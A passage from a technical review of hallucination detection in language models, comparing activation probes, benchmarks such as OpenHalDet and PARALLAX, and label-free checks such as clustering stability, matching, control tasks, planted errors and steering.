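*Grounding Probes* tests the idea on errors that models made on their own. It uses RAGTruth, a collection of responses from six models in which human annotators marked unsupported passages. The observer reads the source, the question and the response, and a logistic regression classifies the response using the observer's average activation over it. Across four observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters, AUROC on 2,700 test responses ranged from 0.879 to 0.894. Asking the same observers whether the response contained anything unsupported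 gave an AUROC of only 0.418 to 0.728, though the researchers used a single prompt and didn't tune it.

Some of the probe's success comes from differences between the six models, whose hallucination rates ranged from 9.3% to 55.8%. A probe can score higher by recognizing the style of an error-prone model. The 14-billion-parameter observer averaged 0.857 within each model's responses, compared with 0.894 across all responses. Leaving one model's responses out of training lowered the score by at most about 0.02.

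The probes transferred unevenly to HaluEval. Without further training, they reached 0.837 to 0.943 on its question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on its dialogues and 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries. RAGTruth includes summaries but no dialogues, so even a familiar task can be hard when the source of the examples changes.

*Grounding Probes* says its researchers knew of no earlier work that probed a separate evaluator, but O'Neill and colleagues had done so the year before.

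An observer model receives only the text, so its probe can detect only what comes from the text and the observer's own knowledge. This may be enough to find claims that a document doesn't support. But a successful observer probe doesn't show what was happening inside the model that wrote the answer, and the region it finds is in the observer's activations.

### Following changes across layers

Other probes look at how an activation changes on its way through the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, measure whether each layer's update follows the attention block or comes mainly from the feed-forward block. For each token and layer, the method works as follows:

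1. Subtract the activation before the layer from the activation after it, to get the update.
2. Measure how far the update extends along each context token's activation, and convert these lengths into shares that add up to 1.
3. Average the layer's attention scores over its attention heads, to show how strongly the current token draws on each context token.
4. Compare the two sets of shares using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they match and at most 1.

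When attention is split 0.8 to 0.2 between two context tokens, the score is 0 if the update is split the same way and about 0.28 if the update is split 0.2 to 0.8. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention drove the update, and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward block added stored knowledge. They average the scores over tokens to get one number per layer, then train a small network on those numbers.

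Across three models and four datasets, this probe beat SAPLMA in 10 of 12 comparisons, with an average AUROC lead of about 0.025. It lost on TriviaQA for Qwen2.5 (0.768 to 0.823) and Llama-3 (0.733 to 0.765). Its AUROC also fell slightly less on new datasets, by 8.6% compared with 10.2% for SAPLMA.

Zhang and colleagues describe the probe as compact because it has fewer than 16,000 parameters. They report 110,000 parameters for SAPLMA, but its architecture has about 1.09 million when the input is a 4,096-dimensional activation. A linear probe on the same activation has only 4,097.

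In Lee and colleagues' tests on ready-made answers, added complexity helped little or not at all. CLAP, which uses a small transformer to combine activations from all layers, averaged 0.928, while logistic regression on the best single layer averaged 0.952. Averaging the predictions of logistic regressions on five layers gave 0.954, a tiny gain, but this method chooses its layers using only training data. Using the middle layer alone gave 0.941.

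Lee and colleagues also tried twelve other designs, and none beat logistic regression. Poor tuning was probably part of the reason. One design joined the activations of three layers, including the middle one, but scored only 0.870, and adding inputs shouldn't lower a well-tuned probe's score that much. Their version of ICR Probe replaced the attention comparison with simpler measures of how activations change between layers, so its score of 0.798 is weak evidence of how well the original would perform.

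The question remains open for answers that models write themselves. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare ICR Probe with a regularized logistic regression. In Lee and colleagues' tests, that kind of regression beat SAPLMA by 0.033, a larger margin than ICR Probe's own lead.

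## How the detectors compare and which errors they miss

Researchers usually test a new detector on models, questions and labels of their own choosing, so a score of 0.88 in one paper may be no better than 0.80 in another. In 2026, two groups each ran a large set of detectors on shared data. Both found that probes trained on labels performed best. But on one dataset, the same probe performed well in one study and no better than chance in the other.

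### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using GPT-4o-mini to label answers. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters each wrote their own answers, and every detector scored the same answers. Detectors that need training learned from 60% of the answers, and another 20% were set aside for testing.

One of the simplest detectors is perplexity, which uses only the probability *p* that the model gave to each token it wrote:

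perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*)

A two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 has a perplexity of about 1.58. The minimum is 1, which occurs when the model gives every token in the answer a probability of 1.

These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B. The third column is an average over eight sets of questions, including the two shown separately:

| Detector | Use of labels | Eight question sets | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
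|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Training | 0.810 | 0.917 | 0.769 |
| MIND | Training | 0.775 | 0.869 | 0.773 |
| Perplexity | None | 0.760 | 0.910 | 0.616 |
| Asking the model to grade its answer | None | 0.716 | 0.878 | 0.551 |
| EigenScore | None | 0.620 | 0.730 | 0.533 |
| ICR Probe | Training | 0.607 | 0.629 | 0.599 |
| HaloScope | Choosing settings | 0.606 | 0.563 | 0.595 |
| Contrast-consistent search | Choosing the true side | 0.555 | 0.590 | 0.532 |

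Li and colleagues trained MIND on the benchmark's labels because the original method, which makes its own labels from Wikipedia, doesn't suit tasks such as writing code. MIND's score therefore doesn't measure the original method. They also trained their version of the semantic entropy probe on hallucination labels. It scored 0.810, while semantic entropy itself scored 0.625.

Perplexity, which takes almost no extra computation, detected errors far better than any activation method that doesn't train on labels. It was also nearly as good as SAPLMA on TriviaQA. SAPLMA's lead was much larger on TruthfulQA, probably because that benchmark's questions elicit misconceptions that a model states with confidence. But part of that lead may come from recognizing the kinds of question that the model tends to get wrong.

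SAPLMA also needs enough labeled examples. To compare how much computing the detectors need, Li and colleagues tested them with Llama-3.2-3B on at most 100 examples from each of four datasets. SAPLMA averaged 0.583, compared with 0.773 for perplexity. On the full datasets, SAPLMA scored higher, at 0.725 versus 0.673 for perplexity. The exact figures from the small test are unreliable because it used only about 20 test answers per dataset, but a probe with thousands of inputs could easily fail with 60 training examples.

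In the benchmark, HaloScope's scores for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B are identical to four digits on nine of the 17 datasets. Two models that write different answers would almost never produce such a match, so at least one set of scores is probably wrong. HaloScope's low ranking doesn't depend on those scores, because it also scored below 0.6 on questions with both Qwen3 models.

The benchmark also makes weak detectors look better than they are. None of its more than 1,000 AUROCs is below 0.5, although random guessing should score below 0.5 about half the time. This is probably because the scoring reverses any detector that ranks answers the wrong way round. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, which leaves about 33 for testing. With that few, random guessing would average about 0.58 after these reversals if half the answers were hallucinations.

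The test set for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA seems to be even smaller. Every AUROC on it is a multiple of 1/128, which is what 64 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer would produce, since a tied pair counts as half. The set could contain as few as eight answers of each kind, in which case one answer could change a score by 0.125.

The overall ranking is more trustworthy than these individual scores because it also holds for a larger model. On seven datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, SAPLMA averaged 0.757, perplexity 0.718, EigenScore 0.631, HaloScope 0.607 and contrast-consistent search 0.599.

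### Prompts that contain the answer

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tests 22 detectors on six datasets and argues that answers leaked into the prompts explain much of the field's apparent progress. In four of the datasets, the model reads a ready-made answer in a prompt that also contains both the correct answer and a false one. For example, a prompt might ask who wrote *Dracula*, label Bram Stoker as the correct answer and Mary Shelley as the hallucination, and end with one of those names. The activations at the end can reflect which labeled answer the final name matches. A probe that learns to detect this match will score very well in the test but be useless when the prompt doesn't include the labeled answers.

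Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a text-only baseline to measure how much the text alone reveals. It represents each answer as a list of word counts, with more weight on words that few other answers contain, and compares two answers by the cosine similarity of their lists. The baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on questions about legal cases, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They consider a detector's score probably due to the leak if it is within 0.05 of the baseline's.

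The published formula for the baseline can't be right, because it compares the false answer with the reference answer. Both answers in a pair would then get the same score, and the AUROC would be 0.5. The baseline presumably compares the answer being scored with the reference. It would then succeed because it has access to the reference, which a correct answer matches almost exactly.

That control is reasonable when the prompt also contains the key. It doesn't measure how much an answer's wording reveals its label when the prompt has no key, and this remains an open question for Lee and colleagues' ready-made answers. A researcher could test this by training a text classifier on some of the answers and evaluating it on the rest.

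DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own detector, provides more direct evidence of the leak. It is a logistic regression on the differences between activations at four of the model's upper layers. On HaluEval, it scored 0.96 with ready-made answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

The other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, have no answer key in the prompt. This table gives some of the AUROCs that Hussain and Kantarcioglu report for Llama-3.3-70B:

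| Detector | Trained on labels | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | Yes | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Variance of activations over ten sampled answers | Yes | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| PRISM, which adds a prompt about truth before reading activations | Yes | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| HaloScope | No | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| MIND | No | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | No | 0.56 | 0.52 |
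| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between sampled answers | No | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| EigenScore | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On HaluBench, the probes trained on labeled data did much better than the other detectors. SAPLMA's AUROC ranged from 0.792 to 0.935 and averaged 0.879 across twelve models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. A version of DRIFT that joined the layers' activations without subtracting them averaged 0.883, slightly more than the full method's 0.879.

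But the paper contradicts itself on points that affect its conclusions:

- The text puts every method between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, while the results table gives 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for PRISM. If 0.78 is right, at least one detector works on this dataset.
- The results table gives the text-only baseline an AUROC of 0.77 on HaluBench, while a diagram puts it at about 0.50. If 0.77 is right, HaluBench also leaks the label through its text, and SAPLMA's lead over the baseline is 0.14 instead of 0.41.
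- DRIFT scores 0.915 on HaluBench in the main results, but 0.804 in a later experiment that also trains and tests it on HaluBench.

HaluBench may not test live generation either, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe it that way. The sample has exactly 250 correct and 250 hallucinated answers, and twelve models generating their own answers would be very unlikely to all produce that split. More likely, they all processed the same fixed set of answers.

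Both benchmarks tested only open-weight models, because outside researchers can't read the activations of closed ones. The largest model tested had about 72 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current models.

### Two scores for SAPLMA on RAGTruth

SAPLMA scored 0.780 on RAGTruth in OpenHalDet, using Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.46 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, using Llama-3.3-70B. The studies also differ in who wrote the answers, who labeled them, how many there were and possibly which tasks they covered.

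In OpenHalDet, the model under test wrote the answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also describe their RAGTruth test as live generation, but they use the dataset's human labels, which apply only to the responses included in the dataset. Two GPT models, three Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B wrote those responses, so Llama-3.3-70B was almost certainly processing other models' text. This alone can't explain a score at chance, because the observer probes in *Grounding Probes* also processed other models' text and reached 0.894.

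The labels come from GPT-4o-mini in one study and from human annotators in the other. If GPT-4o-mini tends to flag long answers, for example, a probe trained and tested on its labels can score well by detecting length. Neither study labeled its answers both ways, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Sample size also matters. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained their probe on about 400 answers and tested it on 100, whereas *Grounding Probes* used 15,090 training examples. With 100 test answers, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06, so their probe's true AUROC could plausibly be as high as 0.58, but not 0.78.

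The mixture of tasks may be the most important difference. RAGTruth asks models to answer questions from passages, summarize news, and describe businesses from structured data. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) noticed that hallucinations are far more common in the business descriptions, and tested a rule that flags every business description and nothing else.

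For Llama-2-7B, their figures imply that hallucinations made up 123 of 150 business descriptions, 52 of 150 answers to questions and 51 of 150 summaries. The rule therefore catches 123 of 226 hallucinations, or 54.4%, and wrongly flags 27 of 224 correct responses, or 12.1%. For a detector that only says yes or no, AUROC is the average of the share of hallucinations it flags and the share of correct responses it doesn't:

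(0.544 + 0.879) / 2 = 0.712

A probe could easily learn this rule, since a linear classifier on the last token's activation identified the business task perfectly. These are the AUROCs for Llama-2-7B on all three tasks together and on each one:

| Detector | All tasks | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every business description | 0.712 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
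| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 |
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 |

The ReDeEP detector compares how much the model copies from its source with how much its feed-forward blocks add. Its score on all tasks combined is higher than its score on any single task, because much of the combined score comes from telling the tasks apart. The same is true of SAPLMA. Logistic regression kept more of its performance on single tasks but was still far from reliable.

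Hussain and Kantarcioglu list their RAGTruth sample as news and questions, which suggests that it left out the business descriptions. Leaving them out would remove the shortcut of recognizing the task. SAPLMA's scores on questions and summaries in Dubanowska and colleagues' tests are also close to the range compatible with 0.46. OpenHalDet, by contrast, reports one score for the whole dataset, so its 0.780 may result partly from recognizing the task.

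The task shortcut doesn't fully explain the performance of the best observer probe in *Grounding Probes*, which still averaged 0.859 when scored within each task. But those within-task scores mix responses from all six models, and the within-model scores, which average 0.857, mix tasks. Scoring the probe on one model and one task at a time would prevent it from raising its score by recognizing the model or the task, and the result could be considerably lower.

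A detector can have a good AUROC and still give poor warnings. For the two models that hallucinated in roughly 10% of their responses, the observer probe's F1 was only about 0.40 with the usual threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.76 over all responses.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A monitor will be used on questions unlike those in its training data. Dubanowska and colleagues tested this by training detectors on RAGTruth and applying them to SQuAD, where answers are also based on a passage. The models wrote their own SQuAD answers, and Llama-3-70B graded them against the reference answers. For Llama-2-7B, the AUROC was 0.514 for logistic regression, 0.552 for SAPLMA and 0.516 for ReDeEP. Logistic regression scored 0.509 when trained only on RAGTruth's question-answering task, the one most like SQuAD.

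The labels changed along with the data, from human annotations to a model's judgments, so a probe that had learned the annotators' habits would also score lower. But the probes also transferred poorly between RAGTruth's own tasks, where the source of the labels stayed the same. Logistic regression scored between 0.446 and 0.560 when trained on one task and tested on another. At the same layer, it scored only 0.556 to 0.601 when trained and tested on the same task, so there was little room for its scores to drop.

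Transfer can also reverse a detector's ranking of answers. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on RAGTruth and tested it on HaluBench, its AUROC was 0.307. Reversing its scores would give 0.693, so the probe had probably found a feature that was more common in false answers in RAGTruth but in correct answers in HaluBench. Without labels from the new dataset, a user wouldn't know whether a high score indicated a false answer or a correct one. DRIFT's best transfer AUROC was 0.725, from HaluEval to HaluBench.

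The observer probes in *Grounding Probes* did better, transferring well to HaluEval's question answering. They had far more training examples, from six models and three tasks, which probably made any one shortcut less useful.

Detectors can also fail when familiar data changes slightly. Levinstein and Herrmann, cited by Dubanowska and colleagues, found that SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance when they negated the test statements. A probe that represented truth should classify "Nakuru is not a city in Kenya" as accurately as "Nakuru is a city in Kenya."

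### Errors that resemble knowledge

Even on familiar data, detectors miss some kinds of error much more often than others. Cheang and colleagues measured this for the association errors and groundless errors described earlier, which they call associated and unassociated hallucinations. They built 12,293 prompts from facts in the database Wikidata, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and had LLaMA-3-8B complete them. It got 3,506 right. They then sorted the 8,787 errors with an attention-blocking test:

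1. Run the prompt and record the probability of every possible next token.
2. Run it again, but block attention to the tokens of the subject's name, so that information about the subject can't reach the end of the prompt.
3. Measure how much the probabilities changed, using the same divergence as ICR Probe.
4. Count the error as an association error if the change exceeds the average change for correct answers. Otherwise, count it as groundless.

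An error counts as an association error if blocking the subject's name changes the probabilities more than it does on average for correct answers, and as groundless otherwise. This rule classed 1,406 errors (16%) as association errors. The cutoff is strict, because many correct answers presumably fall below it too, so the groundless group may include errors that depended a good deal on the subject.

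Cheang and colleagues then tested how well different signals separate each type from correct answers. These are the AUROCs:

| Signal | Association errors, LLaMA | Groundless errors, LLaMA | Association errors, Mistral | Groundless errors, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token's activation | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
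| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The attention result follows partly from how Cheang and colleagues defined the two groups, since they used attention to do it. More surprisingly, page views (last row) detect groundless errors almost as well as the activations do, even though they involve no access to the model. This suggests that a probe can score well largely by detecting whether the model is familiar with the subject. Familiarity doesn't help detect association errors, which involve familiar subjects.

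The mix of errors depends on how well known the subjects are. For the least popular subjects, 94% of LLaMA's completions were groundless errors and 1% were association errors. For the most popular subjects, 34% were groundless errors and 14% were association errors, so association errors made up about 29% of the mistakes in that group.

AUROC is an average over the hallucinated answers, so this mix affects a detector's overall score. If one probe could reach both of the last-token scores for LLaMA, its AUROC on popular subjects would be about

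0.29 × 0.69 + 0.71 × 0.93 = 0.86

and on obscure subjects about 0.93. A benchmark of obscure facts would therefore make the detector look better than it would be in everyday use, where people often ask about well-known subjects.

Cheang and colleagues report that detectors that compare repeated answers also do poorly at separating association errors from correct answers, so many association errors may be the self-consistent ones that Tan and colleagues counted. Training the model to decline questions it gets wrong didn't work well either. After training on groundless errors, LLaMA declined 82% of new prompts that lead to such errors, but also 29.5% of prompts it had previously completed correctly. After training on association errors, it declined only 33% of new prompts that lead to them.

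These experiments used short factual completions and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the proportions may differ for long answers or larger models. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a family of Polish language models, similarly reports that activation dispersion, or how widely activations spread, separates familiarity with an entity from factual reliability across model sizes. Dubanowska and colleagues suggest testing separately for whether a model knows a given entity, instead of trying to detect every hallucination at once.

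A model sometimes gives a false answer even though its activations contain evidence for the right one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied this in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, using models with up to 14 billion parameters. They converted activations from intermediate layers into scores for possible next tokens. They checked whether the first token of the correct answer scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. In a substantial fraction of failures, the correct token scored higher than these alternatives, but the model still output a different token.

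Ruscio and Thompson explain these failures by the selection margin, the correct token's final score minus its strongest rival's. If the scores are 12.1 and 12.9, the margin is −0.8 and the model picks the rival. They also edited the final activation to raise the evidence for the correct token to the level typical of the model's successes. In most models, this made the correct token win in most failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. The check can't serve as a detector by itself because it requires knowing the correct answer.

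Different detectors may suit different errors. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2025) studies this by generating prompts and responses that each display a particular property of hallucination. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares families of detectors on Llama-3.1-8B and finds that perturbing keywords worked best when a specific distraction in the prompt caused the error, while activations and uncertainty worked better on grade-school math, where mistakes can build up over several steps. But the study assigned errors to these categories afterwards, so a monitor can't use them to choose a detector for a new answer.

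## Checking a region without labels

Several of the detectors in those comparisons scored well by recognizing a task, an unfamiliar subject or a style of writing. A region found by clustering can also reflect one of these instead of hallucination, and without labels there is no error rate to reveal the problem. Some checks don't need labels, and it makes sense to run the quick ones first, because a region that disappears under a new random seed isn't worth testing by steering the model.

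### Finding the same region again

The easiest check is to repeat the clustering and see whether the same answers fall in the same cluster again. The researcher varies the random seed, the sample of questions and the layer, one at a time.

The usual way to compare two clusterings of the same answers is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts pairs of answers:

ARI = (*T* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*)

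Here *T* is the number of pairs that share a cluster in both clusterings. If *P*₁ pairs share a cluster in the first clustering, *P*₂ pairs share one in the second, and there are *N* pairs in total, then *E* = *P*₁*P*₂/*N* and *M* = (*P*₁ + *P*₂)/2. *E* is the average value of *T* when answers are shuffled at random among clusters of the same sizes. The ARI is 1 for identical clusterings and averages 0 for random ones.

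Suppose the first run sorts six answers into {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and the second sorts them into {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}. Then *P*₁ = 6, *P*₂ = 7 and *N* = 15. Four pairs (AB, DE, DF and EF) share a cluster both times, so *T* = 4. *E* is 42/15 = 2.8 and *M* is 6.5, which gives an ARI of 1.2/3.7, or about 0.32. Only C moved, but one answer in six is a large change. The unadjusted Rand index, the share of pairs that are together in both runs or apart in both, is higher at 10/15 = 0.67, but random clusterings of these sizes would average 0.51.

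To test a region on resampled data, the researcher can draw two random samples, each with 80% of the questions, cluster them separately, and calculate the ARI on the answers in both. The samples should keep all the answers to a question together, since those answers resemble each other. Changing only the random seed is a weak test. One of Korun's measures looked good over 20 seeds but failed when the number of prompts doubled.

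The ARI describes the whole clustering, so it can stay high even when a small region is lost. Suppose the first run divides 1,000 answers into two clusters of 475 and a suspicious cluster of 50. In the second run, 20 of the 50 move to the large clusters and 20 other answers replace them. The ARI is still 0.92, but the two versions of the suspicious cluster share only 30 of the 70 answers that appear in either, an overlap of 0.43. The researcher should report this overlap for the region.

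Adjacent layers tend to agree because each layer only adds to the vector it receives. If the region exists at layer 15 but not at layer 14 or 16, something is probably wrong, but finding it at all three is only weak evidence that the region is real.

A region that passes these tests is stable across seeds and samples, but it may be unrelated to truth. Clusters that reflect topic would pass easily, as would Farquhar and colleagues' clusters of "Banana" and "Shed" prompts.

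A stable region can contain refusals instead of hallucinations. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, many of them about events after its training data ended. The model answered only 19.5% of the questions about those later events correctly, and all 147 of its refusals were in response to such questions. The refusals formed a distinct cluster in a PCA plot of last-layer activations, made without labels. A researcher who knew only that the model couldn't answer the questions in this cluster might mistake it for a hallucination region.

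### Ruling out simpler explanations

The next step is to find out what the answers in the region have in common. A direct way is to train a classifier to predict, from the text alone, whether an answer belongs to the region. This needs no truth labels, because the clustering already shows which answers belong. The inputs should include the answer's length, topic, language and format, the rarity of its subject (measured, for example, by Wikipedia page views), and counts of individual words, to catch cues the researcher didn't anticipate.

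If the classifier's AUROC is close to 1, the region may be mostly a proxy for one of those features. If it is close to 0.5, none of the measured features explains the region, though an unmeasured one still could.

One of Akarlar's clusters needs this check. Akarlar grouped the 61 prompts by the model's activations before it wrote anything, and one of the five clusters contained 12 of the 13 false-premise prompts that produced both correct and hallucinated answers. Akarlar takes this as evidence that the cluster marks prompts near a boundary between the two outcomes. But these prompts also share a sentence form, as in "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," and the cluster may follow the wording instead. Prompts with true premises, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Brazil," would show which explanation is right. If they land in the same cluster, it reflects the sentence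 form.

Kazei measured how much activations add to the information in a question's text. A probe on Qwen3-1.7B's activations predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and Kazei compared it with four classifiers without access to activations. The strongest of these used the question's domain and expected difficulty. Over all 784 questions, the probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the strongest classifier. On obscure facts from before the training cutoff, it was 2.5 points less accurate. The probe's score comes from the best of 29 layers, so a small positive margin means little. This test used correctness labels, but the same comparison works for region membership.

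The probe's margin depends on the model. On balanced samples of PopQA, it was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had a margin of only 5.8, so size doesn't explain the difference.

Wording alone can also help distinguish truthful answers from false ones. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) trained a logistic regression on sentence embeddings of TruthfulQA's ready-made answers, using vectors produced by a separate text-comparison model. It reached an AUROC of 0.731, which Marín attributes to style, because the truthful answers are longer and more hedged. Lee and colleagues' probes scored much higher on TruthfulQA, at about 0.94, but some of that performance probably comes from the same cues, and a stronger text classifier might score closer to the probes.

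### Matching

If the region's answers are longer than the rest, the region may track only length. It may also track hallucination, because hallucinated answers can be longer, as *The Illusion of Progress* found on several datasets. To distinguish these possibilities, the researcher matches each answer in the region with one outside it that has the same topic, language and format, a similar length and a similarly well-known subject. The researcher then tests whether reclustering the matched answers still separates the two groups, and whether the groups still differ on some sign of error, such as inconsistent answers or failed arithmetic.

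*Grounding Probes* tested how much of its probe's performance came from response length. The probe ranked hallucinated responses above correct ones with an AUROC of 0.894, and length alone scored 0.664. The paper then sorted the responses into ten groups by length and compared them only within each group. The probe still scored 0.881, so length is a minor part of what it detects.

Rarity is harder to deal with because it is also a cause of hallucination. A model makes more things up about subjects it has rarely encountered. Page views alone detected Cheang and colleagues' groundless errors almost as well as the activations did. Matching on page views would show how much of the activations' performance comes from something other than rarity, but it would also remove some of the real signal along with the false one. A region that fails this test may still be a useful warning, though it doesn't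 provide more information than page views do.

Matching also leaves less data to analyze. If nearly every answer in the region is in Finnish and nearly every answer outside it is in English, there are almost no matches. The researcher then has to collect more answers, or accept that they can't distinguish the two explanations with this dataset.

### Random-label controls

If the region comes from a probe trained on pseudo-labels, we also have to consider that a flexible probe can learn almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so every "cat" in the data might have tag 17. Because the tags are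 random, a probe can predict them only by recognizing the word and remembering its tag.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the network's accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo because the network does almost as well on a nonsense task.

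For hallucination, the equivalent control gives each question, topic or subject one random label, shared by all its answers. If a probe trained on these labels scores well on new answers, it has learned to recognize the question, and the real probe could be doing the same. Shuffling labels over individual answers is a much weaker control, because no probe can then predict the labels of new answers, however well it recognizes questions. Lee and colleagues report that their probes scored 0.500 on random labels and cite this as confirmation of selectivity, but the result doesn't show whether the probes benefited from seeing other answers to the same question during training.

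A stricter version shuffles labels only among examples that share a suspected cue, so the cue still predicts the labels but nothing else does. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to success. The success rate depended on where in the text the activation came from, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate, and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control probes' by 0.284 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Someone checking a hallucination region could similarly shuffle the pseudo-labels within each topic.

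*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity because its control task, which uses random tags, is trivial. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control, so the best model for the control just memorizes each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and low selectivity may mean only that the activations make words easy to identify.

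Passing this test shows that the probe picks up more than group identity, but the extra information may not be about truth. If the rule that assigns the pseudo-labels tracks confidence, even a highly selective probe will have learned to detect confidence.

### Planting errors

None of these checks involves a known hallucination. A researcher can create some without labeling answers one by one, by asking questions that have no supported answer:

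- Ask about an invented person, book or theory. One of Akarlar's prompts begins "The Krasnov Effect in quantum mechanics describes". The effect doesn't exist, so any confident description is made up.
- Attach a false citation to a claim, as Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) did for FalseCite, and see whether the model goes along with it.
- Ask a question about a document, then remove the document. Any specific answer is now unsupported, although it may be true.

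The model may still point out the mistake or decline to answer. Researchers have to remove those responses before testing whether the rest fall in the region. A simple rule identifies most refusals.

Each planted case also needs a genuine counterpart that looks as similar as possible. For an invented person, this could be a real but obscure person with the same kind of name. For a missing document, deleting only the sentence that contains the answer is better than removing the whole document, because removing 500 tokens changes the activations for reasons unrelated to hallucination.

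*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models with questions on 3,000 invented subjects and found that models hallucinated more about relations they represent more linearly. Some of the invented names might have looked more real than others, so Gemini 2.5 Flash rated every name on how real, fictional or nonsensical it looked and how well it suited the question. The study also controlled for the length of the name and the prompt. The correlation between linearity and hallucination stayed at about 0.68 with the length controls, and it remained positive for every model when controlling for each rating of the names.

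A region that captures planted errors and leaves out their counterparts responds to at least one kind of hallucination, but a deployed model's natural errors may be of another kind. Questions about invented subjects mostly produce groundless errors, whereas popular misconceptions are closer to the association errors that overlap with correct answers. A region could therefore capture every error about an invented physicist and still miss the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

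Planted errors may also be easier to recognize because of how somebody wrote them. Marín measured this with sentence embeddings instead of a language model's activations. The test was whether the correct answer was closer to the question than the false one, so guessing would succeed on 50% of pairs. There were three sets of false answers:

| False answers | Detected |
|---|---|
| HaluEval, written by ChatGPT | 88–97% |
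| 212 questions, answered from memory by a person who didn't know the answer | 69–78% |
| The same 212 questions, answered by Claude when told to write something false | 73–76% |

HaluEval's false answers may be easier to detect because they differ more from the correct ones. Their average cosine similarity to the correct answers was 0.10 to 0.78, depending on the embedding model, compared with 0.72 to 0.92 for the person's false answers. Marín instead attributes the difference to traces left by the instruction to write something false. That explanation is less likely because Claude had the same kind of instruction, and its false answers were about as hard to detect as the person's. It therefore makes sense to keep the wording of planted cases close to that of their genuine counterparts and to measure how close it is.

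Even then, the test should include some answers that the model writes without being tricked. The mean shift that Lee and colleagues computed from ready-made answers was about as good as chance at detecting the model's own errors.

### Steering into and out of the region

All the evidence so far is correlational. To test whether the region affects what the model writes, a researcher can add a vector during generation to push the activations into the region, then repeat the test with a vector that pushes them out. If the region contributes to hallucination, the model should give more false answers when pushed in and fewer when pushed out. Scoring the answers without labels requires questions with a built-in check, such as arithmetic or the planted cases above.

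The outcome has to be measured from the text the model generates. If the probe that defined the region also scores the result, the experiment is circular. The earlier linear probe, with *w* = (0.6, 0.8), gave the activation (0, 0) a hallucination probability of 0.27. Adding 2*w* raises any activation's score by 2, so the probability for this one becomes 0.73. This would happen even if *w* were a random direction and the model's answer stayed the same. The steering results in *Hallucination Basins* have this problem.

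A large enough push in any direction will damage the output and add errors. The basic control is therefore to push equally hard in several random directions. O'Neill and colleagues don't report this control, so it's hard to tell how much of the change in hallucination rate was specific to their direction.

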